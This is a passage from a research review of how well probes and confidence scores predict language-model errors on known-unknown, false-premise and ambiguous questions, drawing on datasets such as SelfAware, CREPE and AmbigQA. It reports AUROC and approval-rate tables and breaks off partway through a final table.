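No large set of edited pairs exists for known-unknown questions, so Kamiński and colleagues tried to remove the effect of wording statistically. They used the training questions to fit a map from word counts to activations, then subtracted the map's prediction from each question's activations and trained new probes on what was left.

The new probes still separated SelfAware's classes with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, so vocabulary does not explain the whole signal. But the control leaves in any differences in word order and sentence structure that word counts miss. It can also remove real information, because a word like "2050" is part of the reason a question has no answer.

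In all six models, removing the words also improved transfer from SelfAware to SUM, which had been close to chance. The table gives AUROCs after the removal; the last column averages both directions of transfer.

| Model | SelfAware → SUM | SelfAware → SUM and UMWP | SelfAware ↔ KUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
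| Gemma 4 31B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

If known-unknown questions had their own signal, a SelfAware probe should work much better on KUQ than on math. This clearly happens only in Granite. In three other models the advantage on KUQ is 0.02, and in both Gemma models the probe works better on math. In at least some models, differences in style had apparently obscured a signal that known-unknown questions share with incomplete math problems.

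### Whitening the coordinates

The other evidence for a separate known-unknown signal was geometric. Kamiński and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for each cause. They measured the angle between the known-unknown direction and the plane containing the math and passage directions, then subtracted the angle between the math and passage directions. A positive difference means that the known-unknown direction is further from the other two than they are from each other. The difference ranged from 5 to 16 degrees across the six models.

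Such angles depend on the scale of each coordinate. Suppose two differences are (1, 3) and (1, 0), which are 72 degrees apart. If activations vary six times as much along the second coordinate as along the first, dividing each coordinate by its spread turns the first vector into (1, 0.5), and the angle falls to 27 degrees. Whitening rescales every coordinate this way and also removes the correlations between them.

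After whitening, the gap ranged from −2.4 to +1.4 degrees. It was reliably negative in three models and reliably positive in none. The apparent separate direction therefore depended on the choice of coordinates.

This does not show that the causes share a direction. Three perpendicular directions would have a gap of zero. Three directions each 84 degrees from the other two would have a gap of about −2 degrees, because the angle to a plane can be smaller than the angle to either line used to define it. We would expect the whitened results if known-unknown questions were no more distinct than the other two causes, regardless of how distinct all three are.

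### Invented and obscure countries

Wagner also applied a probe trained on SelfAware to the questions about invented and prominent real countries, which all follow the same templates. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model tested, the probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.76. A probe trained on the country questions reached 0.64 on SelfAware.

The genre of SelfAware's questions cannot explain this transfer, because the country questions are not in that genre. Familiarity might explain it. SelfAware's answerable questions come from datasets full of names and facts, so a probe trained on it may partly detect whether a question mentions something the model recognizes, which would also separate France from an invented country. However, the SQuAD-trained probe from Heindrich and colleagues did badly on their celebrity test, which also changes only the name.

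Wagner also ran matched tests on capitals, official languages and currencies. Each group of items contained a familiar country with a correct and an incorrect answer, and an "unknown" country. Wagner fitted the probes on some groups and tested them on others. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the unknown countries.

| Model | Relation | From internal activations | From output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
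| Gemma 2 2B | Capitals | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Languages | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Currencies | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Capitals | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Languages | 0.87 | 0.45 |

The form of the question is fixed, so phrasing cannot produce these results. But the unknown countries are real places such as Nauru and Comoros, and questions about their languages and currencies have answers. Wagner counts any answer about them as an error, even a correct one. The test is therefore evidence of an internal signal for unfamiliar subjects, not for missing answers. The AUROC was still 0.96 in a subset of 30 capital groups where a measure of prominence no longer predicted the label, so the signal reflects more than a country's prominence.

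### Wording in correctness predictors

Correctness predictors can rely on wording too. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared correctness probes with four baselines that had no access to activations. The baseline with the most information also received the question's subject area and a label for its expected difficulty.

The probe for Qwen3 1.7B was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline on 784 factual questions and 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions. Both differences are within the noise. Almost all of this probe's accuracy could have come from detecting which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

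For Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, the probe beat the best baseline by 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from two sets of factual questions. When Kazei moved the probe between datasets without retraining, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label. Some correctness predictors therefore do detect something about the model's own knowledge, but a high score on held-out trivia does not show whether a developer's predictor is one of them.

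### Which claims survive

The evidence for the shared-signal view is strongest for unfamiliar names. The country tests show that models represent unfamiliarity even when the phrasing is fixed, and a correctness predictor could use that information.

Models still appear to represent answerability after controlling for wording, and the main evidence comes from the edited pairs. The evidence that they represent it separately from correctness is weaker, because Wagner's L shape comes from SelfAware and could still reflect style. Repeating the plot on edited pairs, with the answerable versions split into right and wrong answers, would rule out style as an explanation.

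The strong transfer within math and within passages still supports the several-signals view, since word counts are useless on SUM and MuSiQue, but the case for a distinct known-unknown signal does not hold up. Du and Hu also argue against a single general signal, but their own results suggest partial sharing. Moving a direction between impossible math and impossible code lowered its AUROC by only 0.08 on average. Directions fitted to impossible math also separated FalseQA's false-premise questions from lightly edited versions with sound premises, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.90 across eight models.

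Holding a correctness predictor to the same standard would require training it only on answerable problems and then having it score both versions of the blackboard problem. If it detects the missing information, it should give a lower score to the version without "beginning with 1".

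## How often false-premise questions are approved

The edited blackboard problem has no answer because a fact is missing. "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" instead contains a false claim, and every name in it is familiar. A predictor that detects missing information may therefore approve the Google question.

Wagner tested how well several signals detect false premises in CREPE, the collection of questions from a Reddit forum. The sample had 500 questions with a false presupposition and 500 without, none longer than 300 characters. The five chat models from the SelfAware test answered each question in a few words and gave prompted P(IK) and P(True) scores. Wagner also asked them directly, "Does the following question rest on a false or mistaken premise?" and used the probability of "no" as the score.

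The table gives the AUROC for separating sound questions from false-premise ones.

| Signal | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-confidence | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Prompted P(True) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Prompted P(IK) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Direct premise check | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
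| Words of the question alone | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hidden-state probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Hidden-state probe trained on CREPE | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Difference-of-means direction from CREPE | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The first three rows are correctness predictors, and none works well. With about 250 test questions in each class, chance alone can move an AUROC by about 0.05 in either direction, so answer-confidence performs at or near the level of guessing in every model. Fitting a classifier to the confidence measures did not help, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58.

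Prompted P(IK) does somewhat better, but it loses most of the advantage it had on SelfAware. Its score falls from 0.88 to 0.66 in Gemma and from 0.81 to 0.63 in Llama. In the largest model, it does worse than a classifier that only counts the question's words.

P(IK) might fail because it measures confidence in the answer when the defect is in the question. The premise check targets the defect directly, but it raises the AUROC substantially only in Qwen2.5 14B. It makes no difference in Gemma, and in Qwen2.5 3B the AUROC falls below chance because the model labels nearly every question sound. These models seem unable to report which premises are false, regardless of how the prompt is worded.

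The models' hidden states contain more information about false premises than their replies do. The last two rows give results for detectors that Wagner trained specifically on labelled false premises, not for correctness predictors. The probe trained on SelfAware was trained without any CREPE questions, yet it performs almost as well as the probe trained on CREPE. CREPE's questions with and without false premises come from the same forum, so genre differences in SelfAware are unlikely to explain this result.

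Lavi and colleagues derived directions from incomplete passages and found that they transferred less well to CREPE than to SelfAware. On CREPE, the directions had F1 scores of 36 to 46 with their old thresholds and 59 to 62 with new ones. On SelfAware, they scored 71 to 79 with new thresholds. If these scores are averages over the two classes, as in the paper's main tests, guessing on balanced data would score 50.

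The CREPE result does not show that answer-confidence is high on false premises. The forum's answers are long explanations, so Wagner could not grade by string matching and kept the sound questions in a single group, which includes some the models would have got wrong. As on SelfAware, low confidence on those questions could keep the AUROC near 0.5 even if confidence on false premises were also low.

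### From AUROC to approval rate

A stricter threshold blocks more false premises but also more sound questions. To estimate the trade-off, suppose that the scores of the two groups follow normal distributions of equal width. This is an idealisation, since real scores often bunch up near 0 or 1. If the threshold passes a share p of sound questions, the share of false-premise questions it passes is

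$$\text{approval rate} = \Phi\!\left(z(p) - \sqrt{2}\;z(\text{AUROC})\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z its inverse, as before. Take a score with an AUROC of 0.7 and a threshold that passes 80% of sound questions. Then z(0.8) is 0.84 and √2 times z(0.7) is 0.74. The difference is 0.10, and Φ(0.10) is 0.54, so the model would answer 54% of the false-premise questions.

The table repeats this calculation for other AUROCs. The third column assumes that a quarter of incoming questions have a false premise, as in CREPE's test set. The last column instead fixes the approval rate for false-premise questions at 15% and gives the share of sound questions that would pass.

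| AUROC | False premises approved, if 80% of sound questions pass | Share of approved questions with a false premise | Sound questions passed, if 15% of false premises are approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.60 | 69% | 22% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 54% | 18% | 38% |
| 0.78 | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 0.90 | 17% | 6% | 78% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

If the threshold is set so that 80% of sound questions pass, the CREPE figures for answer-confidence imply that the models would answer 71% to 81% of false-premise questions. The range for prompted P(IK) is 60% to 76%, and even the best hidden-state direction would let through 40% of false-premise questions. A predictor with an AUROC of 0.6 would reject a fifth of the sound questions but reduce the share of false-premise questions among those approved only from 25% to 22%.

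The row for 0.98 is typical of hidden-state probes on SelfAware. A developer who assumed SelfAware was representative would expect to approve about one in 50 false-premise questions.

For one of the scores, we can also bound the approval rate without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. Qwen2.5 7B's premise-check score averaged 0.93 on sound questions and 0.84 on false-premise ones. Scores cannot exceed 1, so if more than 32% of the false-premise questions had scored 0.5 or below, their average would have been below 0.84. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore approve at least 68% of them. By the same reasoning, it would approve at least 86% of sound questions.

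### Measured approval rates

Wagner measured approval rates directly for the hidden-state probe trained on CREPE, aiming for a statistical guarantee that it would approve at most 15% of false-premise questions. Wagner chose a threshold on one set of questions, checked the guarantee on a second and measured approval rates on a third, which had 91 false-premise questions. The last column gives the false-premise approval rate that the normal-curve formula predicts from the probe's AUROC and the share of sound questions approved.

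| Model | Sound questions approved | False premises approved | False premises approved, by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13% | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23% | 9% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27% | 7% | 8% |

The probe met the 15% target in all five models, but it also rejected about three-quarters or more of the sound questions. The guarantee accounts for some of these rejections. To be confident that the rate will stay below 15% on new questions, the threshold has to be set for a rate well below 15%, and the safety margin is wide because the second set has only 77 false-premise questions. The guarantee narrowly failed for Qwen2.5 14B, even though its measured rate met the target. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits for each of the four smaller models, it produced a guarantee in only 45 to 55 splits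 per model.

The formula's predictions are close for the three larger models but too optimistic for the two smaller ones. In Qwen2.5 3B, the probe approved sound and false-premise questions at the same rate, so it did no better than chance on this split. Small samples may explain this result. On the second set, the probe approved 17% of sound questions and 6% of false-premise ones at the same threshold.

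A model that declines some questions is in effect applying its own threshold, and that threshold can matter as much as the underlying signal. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model deployed on users' devices. The model answered 69% of 110 false-premise questions, while three comparable models answered about 7%, 13% and 26%. The audited model declined only one of 150 answerable control questions. Its confidence on ordinary factual questions was close to 100% almost regardless of accuracy, so a threshold on that confidence would block very few answers.

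The model refused 31% of false-premise questions and 0.7% of controls, a gap that suggests it can partly tell them apart, although the paper concludes that it fails to recognise when it should not answer. Under the normal-curve assumption, these rates imply an AUROC of about 0.92, and a model that declined 20% of the control questions would answer only about 13% of the false-premise ones. This estimate is fragile because it depends on a single refused control. If the true refusal rate on controls were 2%, the upper end of the paper's interval, the AUROC would be 0.86, and the model would answer 24% of false-premise questions when declining 20% of controls. In either case, much of the 69% approval rate seems to come from how rarely the model declines any question.

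The paper's example of a false-premise question is about a property of something that does not exist. Such questions are probably easier to catch than most questions in CREPE.

### Invented names and false claims about real things

Two pairs of questions from Liu and colleagues show the difference. NEC pairs "What is the capital city of Eprurg?" with the same question about France. FalseQA pairs "Name a reason why human blood is colorless?" with a question about why it is red. "Eprurg" is an unfamiliar word, and a model has no capital to recall for it. The question about colorless blood uses ordinary words and is wrong only in how it combines them.

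Answer-confidence in Gemma 2 2B separated invented countries from prominent real ones with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.49 for CREPE's false premises. In the idealised calculation, a threshold that approves 80% of sound questions would also approve 17% of the questions about invented countries and 81% of CREPE's false premises. Wagner's explanation is that the model is less confident when it identifies a name as fictional, but remains confident when it answers questions with false premises about the real world. The familiarity signal described earlier would produce the same pattern.

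It also fits the result from Becker and colleagues, whose training on recallable claims raised refusals much more for invented names than for FalseQA.

Few false premises resemble invented names. Hu and colleagues sorted FalseQA's questions by type of error, and only 11% concern something that cannot exist, such as the wings in "What's the most common color of human's wings?" Even those questions use familiar words. More common errors are a false property (23%), an impossible action (20%) and a fact moved to the wrong setting (20%), such as a question about Harry Potter's enemy in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The Google question is one of the 8% about events that never happened.

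Such questions are even rarer in CREPE, where Yu and colleagues found that 6% of a sample of 50 false presuppositions assumed the existence of something that does not exist. For example, one person asked what uses the 70 GB that seems to be missing from a 1 TB hard disk. Nothing is missing, because manufacturers and computers count in different units. The other false presuppositions were mostly wrong descriptions of real things (30% false predicates and 22% false properties) or wrong links between facts (22%). A low approval rate on invented names is therefore weak evidence about the approval rate on questions people ask when they are mistaken.

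Some questions fall between these cases, with familiar words around an invented concept. When Liu and colleagues asked about the main ingredients of "Iron Soy Jelly", an invented food, Claude 2 listed water, sugar, iron powder and soybean powder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered seven when asked how many goals Ronaldo scored in his "Skewintenk". These models date from 2023, and newer ones may well handle both questions. But the examples suggest that familiar words can be enough to prompt an answer.

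A false premise can also stop a model from noticing that information is missing. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a math problem asks for a total in dollars but gives no prices. When the question began by stating that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that the problem lacked the financial information needed. When it began with the unsupported claim that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42.

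One could defend the second reply as a correct answer to a hypothetical question. On reading-comprehension questions, however, models sometimes claimed that the invented premise came from the passage. The example suggests that a correctness predictor could miss a false premise. A score that falls when information is missing should be low for the Ohio version, but it may be high for the other version because the made-up price supplies the missing information.

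The approval rate also depends on how obvious the falsehood is. Hu and colleagues found that after training on 256 examples, models with more than a billion parameters could distinguish FalseQA's absurd premises from sound ones with over 70% accuracy. With their best combined training, a model detected 86.7% of the false premises, and so approved about 13%, while objecting to only 1.4% of general questions. The honest mistakes in CREPE are much harder for both people and models to detect.

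### Disputed labels in CREPE

CREPE's labels depend on the most upvoted forum reply, which neither the models nor the probes receive. To estimate human performance, Yu and colleagues gave two people 186 questions and let them search the web. Their macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 70.9 without the reply and 85.1 with it.

Yu and colleagues examined 44 of the errors people made without the reply. In only 23%, the person could not find the evidence or chose the wrong label despite having it. The dataset's label was wrong in 11%, the question was ambiguous in 34%, and web sources disagreed in 23%. In the remaining 9%, people could reasonably differ on whether the false premise mattered enough to correct.

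"Why is Hydrogen so common on Earth and Helium quite rare?" has an ambiguous premise, which is true of hydrogen atoms, found in all water, but false of hydrogen gas. Another question is why 78% of Americans live paycheck to paycheck. A 2019 news report gives that figure, but a 2022 one gives 58%. A third is why things look darker when wet. Some things look darker when dry, but the person asking presumably doesn't need that correction.

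Wrong labels pull every AUROC towards 0.5. If a share ε of the labels in each class is wrong at random, a score with a true AUROC of A has a measured AUROC of

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(A - 0.5)$$

If 10% of labels were wrong, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.90, and a measured 0.78 would correspond to a true 0.85. If 20% were wrong, 0.78 would correspond to 0.97. Label errors could thus make hidden-state probes look much weaker than they are. But they cannot explain the poor results for answer-confidence, because its typical measured AUROC of 0.53 would correspond to a true value of only 0.55 even with 20% of labels wrong.

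The human results are a more realistic benchmark than a perfect score. People with a search engine reached a macro-F1 of 70.9, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80 under the normal-curve assumption, with a quarter of premises false and the best possible threshold. The difference-of-means directions are not far below that, at 0.74 to 0.78. The correctness predictors are well below both.

Another result from Yu and colleagues weakens the case that hidden states contain information the text does not. They trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to classify CREPE questions from the question alone. Its macro-F1 was 66.9, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as Wagner's better directions. They attribute this score to biases in how the questions are distributed. RoBERTa can pick up patterns of phrasing that a word count misses, so the 0.59 for words alone probably understates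 how well a question's wording predicts its class. The comparison is rough because RoBERTa had some world knowledge and trained on about 3,500 questions, far more than Wagner's probes did.

### Trained classifiers and larger models

The correctness predictors in the CREPE test use the model's confidence or its answer to a question. A trained P(IK) classifier might do better, but no published test appears to have applied one to false-premise questions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which is typical of existing transfer tests, trained P(IK) classifiers on ARC, a set of school science questions, and applied them to five other datasets covering science, reading comprehension, common sense and math. The classifiers for strong models transferred to some degree, but these datasets consist of answerable questions.

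Evidence is also missing for larger models. The five models in the CREPE test have at most 14 billion parameters and date from 2024. Developers of frontier models publish how often the model itself rejects a false premise, which is different from how often a predictor approves false-premise questions.

Anthropic's pre-release evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reported in the model's system card, included a false-premise test. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card, the model outperformed the other Claude models tested on nearly all the honesty measures, which include resistance to false premises. In a 2023 test by Liu and colleagues, the best model, GPT-4, declined 65% of the unanswerable questions, which were a mix of false premises and invented names.

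Approving a false-premise question does less harm if the model corrects most false premises. Suppose a predictor approves 70% of false-premise questions and the model accepts the premise in 20% of them. If approval and acceptance are independent, users get an approved answer built on a false premise for 14% of these questions. The figure could be as high as 20% if the predictor approves every question whose premise the model accepts. Such overlap is plausible because a premise the model treats as true is likely to produce both a fluent answer and a high score.

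Performance on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how a new model handles false premises. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes separate tests for factual errors, false premises and missing context. The September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no false-premise test. It reports that, on factual questions answered without search, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Given that result, Mythos 5.1 could accept more false premises than Mythos 5, fewer, or the same number.

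## Ambiguous and incomplete questions

People also ask questions that leave something out. The answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Whether a reply is correct depends on which film the person meant, and a correctness predictor doesn't have that information.

Questions with several acceptable answers can mislead a predictor in either direction. If a model's samples are spread over many right answers, the variation can look like uncertainty. The model can also appear confident because it answers only one reading of an ambiguous question, without stating which, when the user may have meant another.

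### Uncertainty from the question and from the model

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, so a better-informed model would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, start from a formula that separates the part of a model's uncertainty that a clarification would remove:

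$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(Y \mid x, c)\big]$$

Here Y is the model's answer to the question x, and C is a clarification that specifies which reading of x is meant. H is entropy, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two answers. The first term on the right is the entropy that clarification removes on average, and the second is the entropy that remains.

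The table applies the formula to invented cases, treating the two films as equally likely.

| Question and model | Answers | Total entropy | Removed by clarification | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungle Book; knows both films | 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Rodeo hall of fame; guesses between two states | 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Jungle Book; knows the 2016 film, guesses between two actors for 1967 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
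| Jungle Book; always names the 2016 actor | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The uncertainty is purely aleatoric in the first row and purely epistemic in the second, but the total entropy is the same, so a score based on it cannot distinguish an ambiguous question from an obscure one. In the last row the entropy is zero, even though half the users get the wrong film.

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* that the uncertainty left after clarification is not all due to the model's ignorance, because answers can vary even when a question is fully clear and the model knows everything relevant. They therefore divide uncertainty into three parts: the uncertainty that clarification would remove, the variation that remains even for a perfectly informed model, and the model's ignorance, which they estimate from disagreement between models.

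### Questions with many right answers

Kadavath and colleagues give an example from the researcher Owain Evans of a clear question with many right answers: "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A composite integer, such as 12, is a product of smaller whole numbers. There are 74 in this range, so a model that picks numbers from it at random would be right about three-quarters of the time. Its 30 graded samples would produce a P(IK) label of about 0.75, even if the model didn't know what "composite" means.

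The label of 0.75 is an accurate forecast of correctness and is misleading only as a measure of knowledge, because on a question with a single answer the same label would mean that the model usually recalls that answer.

Answer-confidence has the opposite problem. A model that chooses evenly among the 74 correct numbers gives each a probability of 1/74, or 1.4%. A model that chooses evenly among all 100 gives each 1%. Their log-probabilities are −4.3 and −4.6, so answer-confidence barely separates a model that is always right from one that guesses.

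Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Why Don't You Know?* using three versions of the same questions. They used GPT-5 to rewrite questions that had several listed answers, and people checked and often edited the results. One version has a single right answer. Another accepts any answer on the list, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The ambiguous version removes a key detail from the single-answer one, for example by replacing a named region with "that region". This gave 539 sets of three.

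The researchers tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They evaluated each score by its prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is based on how accurate the remaining answers are as the most uncertain ones are discarded. A PRR of 0 means that discarding answers by the score is no better than discarding them at random, and 1 means that the score ranks every wrong answer as more uncertain than every right one. On ambiguous questions, a reply counted as right only if it asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer.

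The table gives the average PRR over the five models. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its own answer is correct.

| Score | Single answer | Many answers | Single answer and ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-confidence | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
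| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

All 16 scores did worse on average when the questions allowed many answers. For answer-confidence, the drop was concentrated in the two strongest models. Its PRR fell only from 0.50 to 0.46 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.52 on Qwen2.5 14B, but the averages imply a fall from about 0.59 to 0.21 for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 together. Stronger models have probably learned more of the acceptable answers and so spread their probability over more of them. They also make few mistakes on these questions, which makes their PRR less precise.

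### Ambiguity that the model does not register

The scores erred in the opposite direction on ambiguous questions. Goloburda and colleagues found that models were less uncertain about the ambiguous questions they answered than about the questions they got wrong, and illustrated this with plots for Gemma 3 12B. A threshold that blocks most wrong answers would therefore let through a larger share of ambiguous questions than of wrong answers.

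Even so, the PRRs imply that ambiguous questions tend to fall between right and wrong answers in uncertainty. Ambiguous questions make up most of the failures in the mixed set (520 of 689 for Llama 3.1 8B), so a score that ranked every ordinary error as most uncertain but treated ambiguous questions like correctly answered ones would have a PRR of only about 0.2. Answer-confidence reached 0.43 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.36 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.39 on Qwen2.5 14B. A phrase like "that region" when no region has been named may also be easier to notice than the missing film in the Jungle Book question.

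*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) explains how a model can be certain about an ambiguous question. It distinguishes world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a given model can produce. If a model can give only the answer for the 2016 film, the Jungle Book question has a world ambiguity of two and a model ambiguity of one. No score computed from that model's answers can reveal the other answer.

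They estimate model ambiguity with a loop called CircleClar. The model lists every plausible answer several times. For each answer, it writes a clarified question that should lead to that answer, then answers it repeatedly. CircleClar keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. For example, it would keep "Scarlett Johansson" if the model could write a question about the 2016 film and then answer it correctly.

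Tang and colleagues tested models on AmbigQA, a set of real search queries for which annotators listed the possible readings and their answers. More capable models could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest missed many of them. A stronger model may therefore look less certain about an ambiguous question because it knows more of the answers.

### Adding an ambiguity classifier

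If uncertainty means different things on clear and ambiguous questions, an error predictor might do better with information about whether the question is ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested this with five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its baseline is a small network that takes one or more of six uncertainty scores and predicts whether the answer is wrong.

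They then trained a separate classifier to estimate the probability â that a question is ambiguous. In one design, â blends two error predictors, one specialised in clear questions and the other in ambiguous ones:

$$\hat{c} = (1-\hat{a})\,E_{\text{clear}} + \hat{a}\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

The classifier detects ambiguity only modestly well, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA, where a language model supplied the ambiguity labels. Single uncertainty scores do much worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, each of the six scores had an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55 for ambiguity on AmbigQA, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for simple classifiers on the model's activations. The scores are weak partly because clear questions that the model gets wrong also look uncertain.

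The table gives the PRR for Qwen3 14B with the blended design. In the last column, the dataset's ambiguity label replaces the classifier's estimate.

| Dataset | Uncertainty scores used | No ambiguity signal | Estimated ambiguity | Labelled ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | All six | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| AmbigQA | Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| TriviaQA | All six | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |
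| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA | Mutual information | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |

Estimated ambiguity improves every row, but the gains are small once the predictor has all six scores. The last column casts doubt on whether ambiguity itself explains the gains. If it did, the dataset labels should help about as much as the estimates, but in the last row the estimates nearly triple the PRR while the labels slightly lower it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the classifier may partly detect difficult questions, which would help predict errors whether or not those questions are ambiguous.

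The improvements may also be overstated, because the researchers chose their training settings using the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they report results on.

In one of their examples of better error prediction, the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers: 256 levels in total, or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. The predictor that used only semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance of an error. A second design, given an ambiguity estimate of 0.53, estimated 0.0%. The ambiguity estimate for the clear question "How many lines are there in a sonnet?" was not much lower, at 0.44.

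The lower figure is better under the dataset's rule, which counts either number of levels as correct. But it also makes the predictor more likely to approve an ambiguous question without checking what the user meant. If half of users want the total and the model always answers 21, the right label is 1 under the dataset's rule and 0.5 under a rule based on what users meant. Training an error predictor on the lenient rule teaches it to tolerate ambiguity that a system would need to detect in order to ask for clarification.

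### Counting interpretations instead of answers

Low scores for ambiguity detection may be due more to the detection method than to the model. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that ambiguity is easier to detect from the possible readings of a question than from the answers to those readings.

They say answers can distort the estimate in two ways. A model that lacks the facts for one reading may reuse the answer to another, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two paraphrases of the same reading differently, which makes the question look more ambiguous than it is. Their method avoids both problems by never answering the question. A model writes possible clarifications, groups those with the same meaning and, in the fullest version, estimates how likely each reading is. The ambiguity score is the entropy over the readings. For "Whose face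 is on the ten-dollar bill?", the American reading would get most of the probability, and the Canadian and Australian ones less.

Across three datasets, this method had an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best method that also generates answers, and it used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. Most of the AUROC gain comes from questions about images and requests to query a database. On AmbigQA, the two approaches are nearly tied, with the best version of each averaging 0.67. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.72 with either.

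Nahum and colleagues want an ambiguity score to stay the same when a different model answers the question, and they count any dependence on that model's knowledge as contamination. Tang and colleagues want the score to reflect the model's knowledge, because a system needs that information to choose its reply. Counting a question's possible readings can also raise false alarms, since different readings may have the same answer. "What is the tallest building in the world?" could refer to height at the highest occupied floor or at the tip of the spire, but the same building may be tallest by both measures.

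Vashurin and colleagues also detected some ambiguity by measuring how answers change across clarifications. With two small Gemma models and a mixed group of models, total uncertainty separated ambiguous AmbigQA questions from clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.52 or 0.53. The part of that uncertainty that clarification would remove reached 0.60 to 0.67. On 1,000 questions paired with deliberately damaged versions, the AUROC was 0.77 to 0.79 for that part and 0.66 to 0.76 for total uncertainty. Missing information thus seems easier to detect when someone has visibly cut it from a question than when the question allows several readings.

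These results support a limited version of the argument. Ordinary uncertainty scores miss most of the ambiguity in natural questions, and better estimates detect some of what they miss. However, none of these methods scores much above 0.7 on AmbigQA.

A single score also doesn't show what to ask the user, so Lee and colleagues divide the first term of their formula among the ambiguous phrases in a question. For "How tall is the tallest building in the city?", the method resolves each ambiguous phrase alone and in combination with the others. A phrase's share is the average amount by which resolving it reduces entropy, and the phrase with the largest share is most worth clarifying.

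### How rarely models ask

Models seldom ask what a question means, even when they can partly detect the ambiguity. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models from 2025 or earlier. In one test the models just answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table covers six of the ten models.

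| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Clarification sought, ambiguous | Clarification sought, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
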